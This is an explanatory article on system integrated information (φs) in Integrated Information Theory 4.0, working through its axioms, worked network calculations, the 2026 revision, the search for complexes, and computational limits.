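# System Integrated Information in Integrated Information Theory 4.0

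## What system integrated information measures, and how it differs from big Phi

Integrated Information Theory (IIT) is a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. His group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has since rewritten its mathematics several times, and the current version, IIT 4.0, dates from 2023. Tononi and his colleagues start from experience itself, whereas many theories of consciousness start from the brain or behaviour and look for the processes that accompany experience. They list the properties they think every experience must have, then work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for them.

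System integrated information, written φs and also known as "small phi", measures how much of its causal power over itself a system, in its current state, would lose if someone cut it at its weakest point. A heap of unconnected switches would lose nothing, so its φs is zero. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) defined φs in *System Integrated Information*. IIT 4.0 adopted their definition, which three of them have since revised. A set of units whose φs is higher than that of every set overlapping it is a "complex", and according to IIT only complexes are conscious. The theory uses a second quantity, Φ or "big Phi", to measure how conscious a complex is.

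### Axioms and postulates

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) is the reference paper for the current version of the theory. It calls the properties of experience "axioms" and the matching physical requirements "postulates".

| | Axiom: what holds of every experience | Postulate: what its physical substrate must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is experience. | Its units can undergo changes and cause them. |
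| Intrinsicality | An experience exists for itself, not for an onlooker. | Its units affect one another, and only those internal effects count. |
| Information | An experience is this particular one. | Its current state picks out one particular cause state and one particular effect state. |
| Integration | An experience is a single whole. | Its units pick out those states together, as separate parts could not. |
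| Exclusion | An experience has definite borders. | It is one definite set of units, the one with the highest φs among overlapping sets. |
| Composition | An experience has a structure of distinctions and relations. | Subsets of its units have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap. |

An example from IIT 4.0 is waking from dreamless sleep to see a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The left half of the scene is not experienced separately from the right half (integration). The scene includes what is in front of the person but not the wall behind their head (exclusion). Within the scene, the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition).

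Albantakis and colleagues also claim that the list is complete. They leave off space, time, the sense of self and several other candidates because, they argue, people can conceive of an experience without them, and sometimes have one through dreams, meditation or drugs. They hold that the postulates are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and they argue for sufficiency on the basis that no further property is essential. If they have overlooked an essential property, a system could meet all the postulates and still experience nothing.

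Everything from existence to exclusion goes into finding a complex by means of φs. Composition comes in only afterwards, and yields Φ.

### Units, interventions and two lamps

In IIT, "physical" means only what someone can observe and manipulate. Suppose two lamps, A and B, are wired so that at every tick of a clock, each copies the state the other had one tick earlier. Each lamp is a unit, an element with two or more states that someone can set and observe. The pair has four possible states. The wiring is slightly faulty, so each lamp copies correctly nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite, independently of the other lamp.

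To find out how the lamps affect each other, the experimenter has to set them from outside rather than just watch them. Two lamps on a common timer might come on one after the other every evening without any wire between them. The experimenter puts the lamps into each of the four states many times and records what follows. In do-operator notation, p(next | do(current)) is the probability of the next state after someone has imposed the current one. These probabilities fill a transition probability matrix, which for these lamps looks like this.

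| Current state | Next: both off | Next: A off, B on | Next: A on, B off | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| A off, B on | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| A on, B off | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Both on | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Each entry is a product of two probabilities (0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9) because the lamps fail independently, and IIT assumes this kind of independence between units in general. The theory's calculations use only the matrix and the system's current state. What the lamps are made of and what they are for play no further role. The calculations give every starting state equal weight, however rarely it occurs, because Albantakis and colleagues want a value that does not depend on what an observer happened to see.

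Suppose A is on and B is off. The probability that the lamps will next be in the state "A off, B on" is 0.81, compared with 0.25 when averaged over all four starting states, so the current state makes a difference to what comes next. The same is true of the past. If the lamps were in the state "A off, B on" one tick ago, the probability of the current state was 0.81, compared with 0.25 by chance. Cause–effect power is this capacity both to undergo changes and to cause them. IIT requires both, so a lamp that only received signals from its partner, or only sent them, would not form one system with it.

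If we cut the wire from A to B and feed B coin flips instead, the probability of "A off, B on" falls from 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. φs measures losses of this kind.

If the wiring had no faults, the lamps would have a higher φs under the 2023 definition. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025; final version published April 2026) revises that definition. Under the revised version, the φs of perfectly reliable lamps would be zero, because they would have only one possible next state.

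### Two symbols, two jobs

In IIT 4.0, φs measures what a candidate system as a whole loses at a single cut. Comparing φs values determines which set of units is a complex. Φ is calculated after the complex has been identified, by adding up the small φ values of all the distinctions and relations within it. A distinction is a subset of one or more units, together with the cause and effect it specifies within the complex. A relation is an overlap in which the causes or effects of distinctions involve the same units in the same states.

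Albantakis and colleagues computed φs and Φ for small simulated networks. Both are measured in ibits, a unit based on the base-2 logarithm of a probability ratio, multiplied by a probability. One network is a ring of six units, each copying its neighbour with some noise. The whole ring is a complex, with a φs of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65 ibits. Its Φ is low because only single units form distinctions, which leaves few relations. Making the ring longer would not change its φs.

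Another network, called a specialized lattice, also has six units in the same state and with the same noise setting, but its cross-connections vary in strength. It too is a single complex. It has 27 of 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations among them. Its Φ is 11,452 ibits, about 1,500 times that of the ring.

No six-unit system could have a φs near 11,452. Marshall and colleagues prove that the φs across a given cut cannot exceed the number of potential connections the cut severs, and six units have at most 30 of those, counting each direction separately. Φ can be far larger because the number of possible relations grows as a double exponential. The upper bound for n units is 2^(2^n − 1) − 1, which is about nine billion billion for six units. The lattice's Φ of 11,452 therefore mostly reflects how many ways its 27 distinctions can overlap, and does not measure the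 strength of its weakest link.

Nor does one quantity fix the other. Albantakis and colleagues also built three-unit devices that do the same job, counting eight inputs before giving an output. Two of these have the same φs, 2 ibits, yet the Φ of one is 21.01 and that of the other 3.64. (Both devices are deterministic, so by the revised formula the φs of each would drop to zero. The example illustrates the 2023 definitions and should not serve as a current verdict on the devices.)

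Both quantities also depend on the state a system is in and on the states it could have been in. A five-unit network in the same paper has a φs of 1.1 ibits and a Φ of 22.26. Switching one of its units from on to off barely changes φs and lowers Φ somewhat. Disabling that unit instead, so that it is fixed in the off position, shrinks the complex to four units and lowers Φ to 3.35, even though every unit is in the same state in both cases. The paper's prediction for brains is that silent neurons contribute to an experience if they are in working order, but not if they are disabled.

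### How φs came back, and why its authors wanted a unique measure

Older writing on IIT uses these symbols differently. IIT 2.0, from 2008, already ranked systems by a system-level value, but one based only on causes. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented IIT 3.0, which reversed the order of work. It first unfolded the structure inside a candidate system and only then tested, by cutting, whether that structure was integrated. Its big Φ therefore depended on a partition and also stood for the quantity of consciousness, which probably explains much of today's confusion. IIT 4.0 returned to the system level, included effects as well as causes, and used φs to measure the system's integration and Φ to measure the quantity of consciousness.

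IIT 4.0 also changed how it measures the difference between the probability distributions of the intact and cut systems. Many such measures exist. IIT 2.0 used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. IIT 3.0 used the earth mover's distance, which treats distributions as piles of soil and measures the work needed to reshape one into the other. The choice of measure can change the resulting values and so, potentially, the complex that the theory identifies. Albantakis and colleagues find this unacceptable on principle. They argue that an experience is the way it is, so its physical measure should not depend on a theorist's preference among formulas.

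System integrated information uses the intrinsic difference, which the theory's developers had earlier proved to be the only measure with three properties that they match to its postulates. The measure is zero exactly when a system makes no difference. It grows when reliable units join the system and shrinks when noisy ones do, and it applies to one specific state instead of averaging over all states.

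Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the intrinsic difference falls when noise is added. A single lamp whose next state is certain scores 1 ibit, because that state has probability 1, twice the 1/2 expected by chance. If a second lamp comes on or off at random, each joint state the pair might reach has probability 1/2, which is still twice the 1/4 expected by chance. But the intrinsic difference weights that doubling by the probability of the state, so the score drops to half an ibit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would stay at 1 bit.

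Mathematics can't settle whether an idle, noisy neighbour should halve a system's score. The uniqueness proof assumes the three properties, so it will persuade only those who already accept them. It also covers only the intrinsic difference, not the whole procedure for calculating φs. Albantakis and colleagues leave open how best to treat the units outside a system and how to resolve ties. Mayner and colleagues kept the intrinsic difference but changed what goes into φs.

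### The identity claim and the dispute over the axioms

IIT claims that an experience is identical to the structure of distinctions and relations unfolded from a complex. The structure's make-up is the quality of the experience (why it feels like seeing a wall and not like hearing a bell), and Φ is its quantity. The units are only what an outsider can observe and manipulate. Albantakis and colleagues call the claimed identity explanatory, meaning that every property of an experience should be fully explained by a property of the structure. The calculation of φs does not establish it, so one can accept φs as a measure of how far a system's causal power resists division and still reject the identity.

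*Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time for Integrated Information Theory* (2024) reports that the philosopher Tim Bayne questions whether the postulates can be deduced from the axioms, and even whether they are the best explanation of them. For example, even if every experience is a single whole, it does not follow that the neurons behind it must have irreducible causal power over one another, still less that the right test is the loss at the weakest cut. The paper also reports the philosopher Keith Frankish's objection that the axioms rest on introspection, which is notoriously unreliable.

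Albantakis and colleagues in effect concede the complaint about deduction. They describe the step from axioms to postulates as an "inference to a good explanation", which they want people to judge by its scope, simplicity, coherence and testable predictions. That is a fair way to defend a scientific hypothesis, but it doesn't answer the second half of Bayne's question, since a good explanation need not be the best one.

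They concede less about the axioms. They argue that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unitary ends up conceiving of two unitary experiences. This makes the axiom hard to refute, but it may also make it close to a definition of "one experience", and a definition gives little guidance about which physical systems have experiences.

The theory's proponents have also expressed doubts about its axioms. Tononi and Koch (2015) wrote in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* that it remained open whether the axioms were valid, complete and independent of one another. By 2023 the claim that the axioms were complete had become firm, but Albantakis and colleagues still end their paper with a list of ways IIT could be wrong. One is that the axioms, or their formulation as postulates, may not be sound and unique.

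## How φs is calculated for one system

Anyone can calculate φs from a system's transition probability matrix and current state, whether or not they accept the theory's axioms. The revision by Mayner and colleagues changes only the last step of the calculation that Marshall and colleagues published. An example with two units can show the whole calculation. Suppose units A and B copy each other at every tick. A copies B correctly with probability 0.9, and B copies A correctly with probability 0.8. Both are currently on.

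This pair has no units outside it. If there were any, Marshall and colleagues would hold them at their current state for both causes and effects. The 2026 paper does the same for effects, but for causes it averages over the states those units may have been in one tick earlier.

### Repertoires

The effect repertoire is the row of the matrix that gives the probabilities of the four next states given that both units are on now. The units fail independently, so both stay on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

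The cause repertoire gives the probabilities of the four previous states. Write s for the current state, c for a possible earlier state, and p(s | c) for the probability that c, once imposed, leads to s. Bayes' theorem, with all earlier states equally likely beforehand, then gives the probability that c came before s:

p(c | s) = p(s | c) ÷ (the sum of p(s | c) over all possible c)

In this example the sum is 1, so the division changes nothing. In the four-unit networks further down it changes a great deal.

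| State | Probability as next state | Intrinsic effect information | Probability as previous state | Intrinsic cause information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.72 | 1.099 | 0.72 | 1.099 |
| A on, B off | 0.18 | −0.085 | 0.08 | −0.132 |
| A off, B on | 0.08 | −0.132 | 0.18 | −0.085 |
| Both off | 0.02 | −0.073 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

The two middle rows swap their values because B copies less reliably than A. "A on, B off" comes next if A copies correctly and B fails (0.9 × 0.2), but it came before only if A failed and B copied correctly (0.1 × 0.8).

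### Intrinsic information

The intrinsic information columns measure how strongly the current state points to each candidate. For a possible effect state e the formula is

intrinsic effect information = p(e | s) × log2[p(e | s) ÷ p(e)]

Here p(e) is the chance level, the probability of e averaged over all starting states, which is again 0.25 for every state of the pair. The logarithm, which Marshall and colleagues call "informativeness", measures how far the current state raises the probability of e above chance. The factor in front is "selectivity", or how much of the total probability falls on e. For "both on", the product is 0.72 × log2(0.72 ÷ 0.25) = 0.72 × 1.526 = 1.099 ibits.

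The cause formula has the same shape:

intrinsic cause information = p(c | s) × log2[p(s | c) ÷ p(s)]

Only the selectivity factor uses a backward probability. The logarithm still uses forward probabilities because it measures how much the earlier state raised the probability of the present one.

The system's cause state and effect state, c′ and e′, are the ones with the highest intrinsic information. Marshall and colleagues justify taking the maximum by a "principle of maximal existence", according to which what exists is what exists the most. In the example, "both on" is both the cause state and the effect state, because every other state is less likely than chance and so has negative intrinsic information. Selecting "both on" as the effect state doesn't mean it will occur next, since the pair will be in some other state at the next tick 28% of the time.

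Marshall and colleagues use a network of four units to show how an unreliable unit lowers intrinsic information. In the first version, every unit follows its own rule without error, and each of the 16 states has exactly one successor and one predecessor. Cause and effect information are therefore both log2(16) = 4. In the second version, one unit goes to the state its rule specifies with probability 0.6 and to the opposite state with probability 0.4. Both values drop to 1.95 as printed (the formula gives 1.958), which is well below the 3 that three perfectly reliable units could score on their own.

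The third version has no noise, so the network's next state is still certain, but one unit follows the same rule as another. Two of the 16 states now lead to the chosen effect state, so its chance level rises from 1/16 to 1/8 and effect information falls to 3. Cause information falls further, to 1.5, because the current state has two equally likely predecessors, each with a selectivity of a half. The paper calls this ambiguity about the past "degeneracy".

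### Cutting, and why a cut has a direction

So far the pair could be two separate things that happen to score well together. To test for that, Marshall and colleagues divide the system into two or more parts and cut each part's inputs, its outputs or both. As with the lamps, cutting a connection means replacing it with uniform noise. If θ stands for a partition and pθ for the probabilities that remain after it, the losses are

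φe(θ) = p(e′ | s) × log2[p(e′ | s) ÷ pθ(e′ | s)]

φc(θ) = p(c′ | s) × log2[p(s | c′) ÷ pθ(s | c′)]

These formulas are the same as those for intrinsic information, except that they compare the intact system with the cut system instead of with chance. The cause and effect states and the selectivity term are still those of the intact system.

A cut can also make the chosen state more likely, for instance by silencing an input that made it less likely, in which case the logarithm is negative. The published 2023 paper sets negative values to zero, but the preprint lacks this rule and the 2026 paper prints the two formulas without it. The loss at θ is the smaller of φc(θ) and φe(θ), since IIT requires both causes and effects. Marshall and colleagues appeal here to a "principle of minimal existence", which states that nothing exists more than the least it exists.

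For two units, the different ways of labelling the parts come down to three distinct cuts. Cause and effect losses are equal in each.

| Connections cut | Probability of "both on" after the cut | Loss in ibits | Possible connections cut | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.488 |
| B to A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.611 | 1 | 0.611 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.099 | 2 | 0.549 |

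Some cuts are made in only one direction because, as Marshall and colleagues point out, a part may receive signals from the rest of the system but send none back. Suppose B had no effect on A, which came on at random, while B went on copying A. The probability of "both on" would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Cutting both directions would lower it to 0.25, a loss of 0.271 ibits, and the pair would wrongly count as integrated. Cutting only the direction from B to A would leave the probability at 0.4 and the loss at zero, because B contributes nothing to A.

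### The minimum partition

Partitions that sever more connections tend to do more damage, so a comparison of raw losses would favour small cuts. In a six-unit system, cutting the inputs to one unit severs 5 possible connections, and cutting one direction between two halves severs 9. Marshall and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the largest loss that the partition could produce in any system of that size. This maximum is the limit mentioned earlier, the number of possible connections cut. Their Theorem 1 puts it as a formula:

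maximum of φs(θ) = the sum over all parts of (units in the part) × (units whose outputs to that part θ cuts)

A connection counts whether or not the system has a wire in that place.

The loss at θ can't exceed φe(θ), and since selectivity is at most 1, φe(θ) can't exceed the logarithm in its formula. The units are independent, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per unit. If the cut removes m two-state inputs from a unit, the unit's probability of reaching the chosen state becomes an average over the 2^m possible settings of those inputs. One of these is the actual setting, so the average is at least 1/2^m of the original probability, and the unit's term is at most log2(2^m) = m. Summing over the units shows that the loss is at most the number of connections cut.

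The minimum partition θ′ is then the one with the smallest relative loss:

θ′ = argmin over θ of [φs(θ) ÷ number of possible connections θ cuts]

φs = φs(θ′)

The last column of the table settles it for A and B. The smallest value is 0.488, for the cut from A to B, which is the less reliable connection. So φs = 0.488 ibits. (Mayner and colleagues print "argmax" in this formula, but their own text describes a minimum, and their software, PyPhi, minimises.)

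φs itself is the undivided loss. According to Marshall and colleagues, the ratio locates the fault line by the strength of the connections across it, independently of how many parts there are and how big they are. Once the fault line is known, φs is supposed to say how much the system as a whole would lose there, and that is an absolute amount. For A and B the distinction makes no difference, because the minimum partition cuts just one connection.

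If two units copy each other with equal reliability, all three cuts have the same relative loss, and the tie rule selects the one with the largest absolute loss. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) calculates φs for two such units with reliability 0.75. Either single cut loses 0.329 ibits and the double cut loses 0.658, so φs is 0.658. If one unit's reliability rises to 0.76, the tie disappears, the minimum partition is a single cut, and φs drops from 0.658 to about 0.333. No two physical components are exactly alike, so the higher value looks like an artefact of the tie rule. The jump does not occur in noisy copy rings of three or more equally reliable units, where Tanabe proves that the minimum partition always cuts exactly two of the actual wires.

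### Fault lines in four-unit networks

A second set of examples from Marshall and colleagues keeps the noise constant and varies the wiring. Each of four units sums its weighted inputs, counting "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and turns on with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3 × sum)). The weights into each unit sum to 1, and all four units are off.

In the ring, each unit's input weights are 0.4 from one neighbour, 0.3 from the other, 0.2 from itself and 0.1 from the unit opposite. In the second network, the weights are 0.3 among A, B and C, and 0.2 between each of them and D. The third network consists of two pairs, with weights of 0.4 within each pair and 0.15 between units in different pairs.

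| Wiring | Minimum partition | Possible connections cut | φs in ibits | Share of intrinsic information retained | φs per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Between two neighbouring pairs, both directions | 8 | 0.339 | 48.1% | 0.042 |
| Three and one | From D to the other three | 3 | 0.063 | 10.0% | 0.021 |
| Two pairs | Between the pairs, both directions | 8 | 0.148 | 21.2% | 0.018 |

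The cause side determines φs in all three networks. In each network, units that are all off stay off together with probability 0.823, so the next state is fairly predictable. The previous state is less certain, because other states often lead to "all off" too. In the ring, the probability that the previous state was "all off" is only 0.307. At the minimum partition, the effect side loses about 0.91 ibits and the cause side loses 0.339. φs is the smaller of the two, 0.339 ibits.

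The ring also shows that φs is not always the smallest loss a cut can cause. With these weights, cutting the three inputs to a single unit would lose about 0.205 ibits, well below the 0.339 lost by cutting between the pairs. But the input cut loses 0.068 per connection, against 0.042 for the cut between pairs, so the cut between pairs counts as the weakest point. Similarly, the cut between the two pairs in the third network loses slightly less per connection than the cut around D in the second. The third network still has more than twice the φs because its cut severs more connections. "Weakest point" in the definition of φs therefore refers to loss per connection, and a different normalisation could select a different cut and give a different φs.

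### The 2026 revision

Under the 2023 formulas, φs rises as the units copy each other more reliably. If A and B copied each other with probabilities 0.999 and 0.99, φs would rise from 0.488 to 0.975 ibits, and with perfect copying it would be 2 ibits. Mayner and colleagues think this is wrong in principle, and their example is a single unit that always keeps its current state. An experimenter can switch it on and off, watch what happens and conclude that it copies itself. But if the unit is left alone in the "on" state, "on" is its only possible past and future state. Mayner and colleagues argue that a system without alternatives cannot make a difference to itself.

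They accordingly rename the old intrinsic information "intrinsic specification" and set beside it a second quantity, intrinsic differentiation:

effect differentiation = −log2 p(e′ | s)

cause differentiation = −log2 p(c′ | s)

This is zero when the chosen state is certain and grows as that state becomes less likely. It resembles entropy, but entropy averages over all possible states, while differentiation concerns only the one that the system picks out. The choice of cause and effect states doesn't change, nor does the search for the minimum partition. Only the last step does:

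φs = the smallest of φc(θ′), φe(θ′), the two specifications and the two differentiations

For A and B, differentiation is −log2(0.72) = 0.474, just under 0.488, so φs falls to 0.474. With reliabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, the chosen state has probability 0.989 and a differentiation of 0.016, so φs falls from 0.975 to 0.016. Theorem 1 still gives the denominator for finding the minimum partition, but only deterministic systems can attain its bound, and all deterministic systems now have a φs of zero.

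In the first set of four-unit examples, the cap reduces the intrinsic information of both the deterministic network and the one with a duplicated unit to zero, because each has only one possible next state. The network with the noisy unit, which had less than half the deterministic network's value before the cap, still has 0.737 ibits and now ranks above both. The cap may not affect noisier systems. Among the three wirings, it changes only the ring's φs, which falls from 0.339 to 0.280.

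A single unit shows the trade-off most simply. It has no parts to separate, so its φs is just its intrinsic information. If it keeps its state with probability p, where p is above one half, then

φs = the smaller of p × log2(2p) and −log2(p)

As p increases, the first term rises and the second falls. They are equal at p = 0.744, where φs reaches its maximum of 0.427 ibits. A unit that keeps its state about three-quarters of the time thus has more intrinsic cause–effect power than one that always keeps it.

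Larger systems can do better, though how much better depends on their wiring. Mayner and colleagues consider systems that go to one state with probability p and spread the remainder evenly over all the others. The best p falls as units are added, while the attainable intrinsic information rises, to about 1.54 ibits for six units. A ring of noisy copiers gains much less from its size. Tanabe derives an exact formula for n units of equal reliability r, all in the same state:

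φs = the smaller of 2 × r^n × log2(2r) and −n × log2(r)

The maximum is 0.747 ibits for two units, 0.888 for five and 0.943 for ten, and it never reaches 1. In a long ring at the setting that gives the maximum, each unit is almost perfectly reliable, but the ring as a whole has only about an even chance of entering the selected state.

Mayner and colleagues say they revised the formula to match the postulate of intrinsicality, and they cite no experiment that required the change. The argument about the copying unit is weak on one point, because it is unclear why the states an experimenter could impose should count towards specification if they don't count as alternatives for the unit itself. The chance level for specification is an average over exactly those states. For a perfect copier, the revised theory uses the "off" state to establish that being on makes a difference, then excludes it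 when counting what else could happen.

A zero at one level of description doesn't imply a zero at every other level, because intrinsic differentiation depends on the grain, the scale at which we define the units. Mayner and colleagues point out that a coarse unit can have several possible next states even when its components are nearly deterministic, because many different arrangements of the components count as the same coarse state.

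## Finding complexes, and why the calculation does not scale

The calculation so far starts from a given set of units. IIT also needs a way to choose the set, because most networks contain many overlapping sets with a φs above zero, and under the exclusion postulate a unit can belong to only one complex. Marshall and colleagues compute φs for every subset of the units, declare the subset with the highest value a complex, and discard every other subset that shares a unit with it. They then repeat the search among the remaining units until none are left. The units of earlier complexes remain as background conditions, so the values from the first round still hold in later ones.

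A set of units can be well integrated and still not be a complex if an overlapping set has a higher φs. In one six-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues describe, the whole network has a φs of 0.15 ibits, but a subset of four units has a φs of 0.27 ibits, so the subset, rather than the whole network, is a complex.

Repeating the search also loosens the definition of a complex slightly. Suppose {A, B} scores 0.5, {B, C} 0.4 and {C, D} 0.3, and every other set scores lower. {A, B} has the highest score, so it is a complex, and {B, C} is excluded because it overlaps {A, B}. {C, D} can then become a complex, even though it overlaps {B, C}, which had a higher score. Albantakis and colleagues therefore describe scoring higher than every overlapping set as a sufficient condition for being a complex.

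### Eight units, three complexes

Marshall and colleagues demonstrate the search on eight units that follow the same noisy threshold rule as their four-unit networks. Units A to E form a ring. Each receives a strong input from the unit before it (weight 0.45), weaker inputs from the other three (0.225, 0.1 and 0.1) and almost none from itself (0.025). F's main input is its own previous state (0.769). G and H drive each other with the same weight but are much noisier. All other connections have a weight of 0.033.

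| Round | Subsets competing | Complex found | φs in ibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | {F} | 0.49 |
| 2 | 127 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3 | {G, H} | 0.06 |

The single unit F has a higher φs than the ring of five, even though with all units off the ring has slightly more intrinsic cause information, about 0.52 ibits against 0.49. A single unit has no parts to separate, so all of F's 0.49 counts as φs, whereas the ring's φs is only what it would lose at its weakest cut. The ring's past is also more ambiguous. The probability that its previous state was "all off" is only about 0.2, compared with 0.78 for F, and that probability multiplies every loss on the cause side.

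F and the ring share no units, so both are complexes, and according to IIT both are conscious. F's higher φs doesn't make it the more conscious of the two, since Φ measures that. (The 2026 cap would lower F's φs to about 0.18, which leaves the order unchanged.)

The ring has the highest φs in its round because its loop of strong connections is complete. As units are added to A one at a time, intrinsic information rises with each addition, but φs stays low until the fifth. In {A, B, C, D}, D's strong output goes to E, which is outside the set, so a partition can cut all of D's outputs to the other three units without cutting a strong connection. (Marshall and colleagues write "inputs" here, but the direction of the loop they describe implies outputs.) Adding E closes the loop and removes this weak point. Adding F, G or H as a sixth unit creates a new one, because only connections of weight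 0.033 join it to the rest. With F included, φs would drop to about 0.01.

Noise can also break up a complex. Mayner and colleagues varied how reliably the units respond in the specialized lattice, the six-unit network with the very high Φ. At the original setting of 4, all six units form one complex. Below a setting of about 0.78, the lattice splits into pairs.

In a symmetric network, two overlapping sets can tie for the highest system integrated information. Marshall and colleagues exclude both as indefinite and continue the search without them. Albantakis and colleagues instead choose the system with the next highest value that is not tied. Exact ties are unlikely outside models, but in a near-tie, a tiny difference in wiring can determine which of two overlapping sets is conscious according to IIT.

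### Grain

The eight-unit search assumes that the units are already known. In a brain they could be regions, groups of neurons, single neurons or molecules, and a time step could last anything from microseconds to minutes. IIT requires one definite grain and selects the one that gives the complex the highest φs. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), by Tononi and colleagues, gives the example of minicolumns, which are groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons. If these were the units of a brain's main complex, neither single neurons nor larger regions could also be its units. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), the units of a complex should typically be "macro units" made of many smaller ones.

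A macro unit is a set of micro units together with a rule that translates their joint states into its own, such as "on if both are on". The set must be "maximally irreducible within", which means that its φs, when treated as a system, must be higher than that of any system built from part of it, including systems of smaller macro units. Its φs need not exceed that of larger or partly overlapping sets, because it is a building block and not a complex. Without this condition, a theorist could treat two unconnected switches as a single unit even though they lack unity. Among the groupings that qualify, IIT selects those that maximise the φs of the whole complex, not their own.

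Mayner and colleagues test this on two units that work as imperfect AND gates. If both are on, each stays on with probability 1 − p. If both are off, each comes on with probability p, and if just one is on, the other's chance of coming on rises by only 0.01. The pair qualifies as a macro unit for every p between 0 and 0.5, but its φs as one macro unit exceeds its φs as two micro units only when p is above 0.096. Below that, the macro unit's next state is nearly certain, so its low intrinsic differentiation limits φs. Earlier work had used p = 0.05 to show that a macro description could beat the micro one, but under the revised formula the micro description has the higher φs at that value.

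### Counting the cost

A full search has to cover every subset, and every way of cutting each subset. For a system of n units, the number of labelled directional partitions is

the sum, for K from 2 to n, of S(n, K) × 3^K

where S(n, K) is the number of ways to divide n units into K parts. The 3 stands for the three labels a part can have (inputs cut, outputs cut or both). Some labels describe the same cut, so the number of distinct cuts is smaller.

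| Units | Subsets | Entries in the transition probability matrix | Labelled partitions of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 256 | 306 |
| 8 | 255 | 65,536 | 681,867 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,048,576 | 48,718,566 |

Across all its subsets, the eight-unit example has about 1.87 million labelled partitions. That covers one of its 256 possible states, at one grain.

Searching across different grains multiplies the work again. There are 14 ways to sort the four joint states of two units into "on" and "off" with at least one state in each, and 65,534 ways to sort the sixteen states of four units. IIT's restrictions rule out some of these, but Albantakis and colleagues say the search must still build up from the finest grain in repeated rounds.

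Even with unlimited computing power, the measurements would be out of reach. The units act independently given the current state, so a researcher can store the transition probability matrix compactly, with one probability per unit in each row. But filling in the rows still requires putting the system into each of its 2^n states and observing what follows. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If each were either on or off, there would be about 10^91 states to impose, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

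### PyPhi, shortcuts and a rival measure

Researchers do these calculations with PyPhi, a Python package that the theory's developers maintain. *PyPhi*, the 2018 paper that introduced the package, describes a tool for discrete systems of binary elements. Albantakis and colleagues say that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. According to PyPhi's project page, the version for IIT 4.0 is still in development and the standard packaged release implements IIT 3.0, so anyone who installs that release gets results from the older version of the theory.

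One of its shortcuts, the "cut one" approximation, considers only cuts to the inputs or the outputs of a single unit, so eight units need 16 cuts. It misses any minimum partition that runs between larger groups. In the four-unit ring with a φs of 0.339, the true minimum partition runs between two pairs. Applied to φs, the shortcut would select a cut to the outputs of one unit and return about 0.13.

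PyPhi also includes formulas that put upper limits on integrated information without the full search. An upper limit can rule out a candidate if the limit is below a value that some overlapping set is known to reach, but it can't show that the candidate has a higher value than every overlapping set, as a complex must.

A more radical option is to change the measure. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, proposes to define integration as synergy, the information that several sources carry about a target only in combination. For example, if a unit comes on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, neither input alone gives any information about the unit's next state, but together they determine it. If Griffith's measures are used without IIT's normalisation step, the weakest cut always divides a system into two parts, so a search for the weakest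 cut in an eight-unit system has to check only the 127 ways of splitting it in two.

Dropping the normalisation gives up the search for fault lines in IIT's sense, because the weakest cut may only separate one unit from the rest. Griffith's approach also doesn't select a single cause state and effect state, and it changes what "integrated" means. Two units that copy each other perfectly score 2 ibits on the cause side under the 2023 formula but zero under Griffith's, because each wire carries its information separately. Griffith thinks zero is right, and doubts that two brain hemispheres that only copied each other would share one experience.

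Griffith's strongest evidence comes from three threshold networks, each with three units. As the units' thresholds become more varied, the average cause value under the 2023 formula falls from 0.75 to 0.05 to 0, while the synergy value rises from 0.15 to 0.43 to 0.60. If integration should increase with complexity, synergy does better here. However, the version closest to φs, which takes the smaller of the cause and effect values, is zero for every example system Griffith tried. Computing synergy for four or more sources is also still a research problem, and the proposal does not reduce the number of subsets or the size of the matrix.

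### What stands in for φs in brains

Nobody has computed φs for a brain, so researchers test IIT with substitutes. The best known is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response at the scalp, and measure how much the recording can be compressed. The index is high when the response is widespread and varied. Mayner (2023), in *Integrated Information Theory*, reports that the index has reliably tracked whether people are conscious across waking, dreaming, dreamless sleep, several kinds of anaesthesia and brain injury.

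This impressive clinical record supports φs only weakly. The index does not partition the system or compare overlapping sets, so it cannot locate a complex or its borders. Any theory that ties consciousness to widespread and varied cortical activity would predict much the same results.

Another substitute is differentiation in the older sense of how varied a system's activity is (not the 2026 quantity). Mayner cites a 2016 proof that the variety of states a system can enter limits its average integrated information, as the theory then defined it. High integration therefore implies high variety, but not the reverse, so variety can stand in for integration only where researchers already assume that the system is integrated. In Mayner's experiments on mice, natural films evoked more varied activity than scrambled ones in the upper layers of two visual areas. A decoder could identify the films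 well from all five areas recorded, which suggests that variety measures something other than the information available to an observer, but doesn't show that it measures φs.

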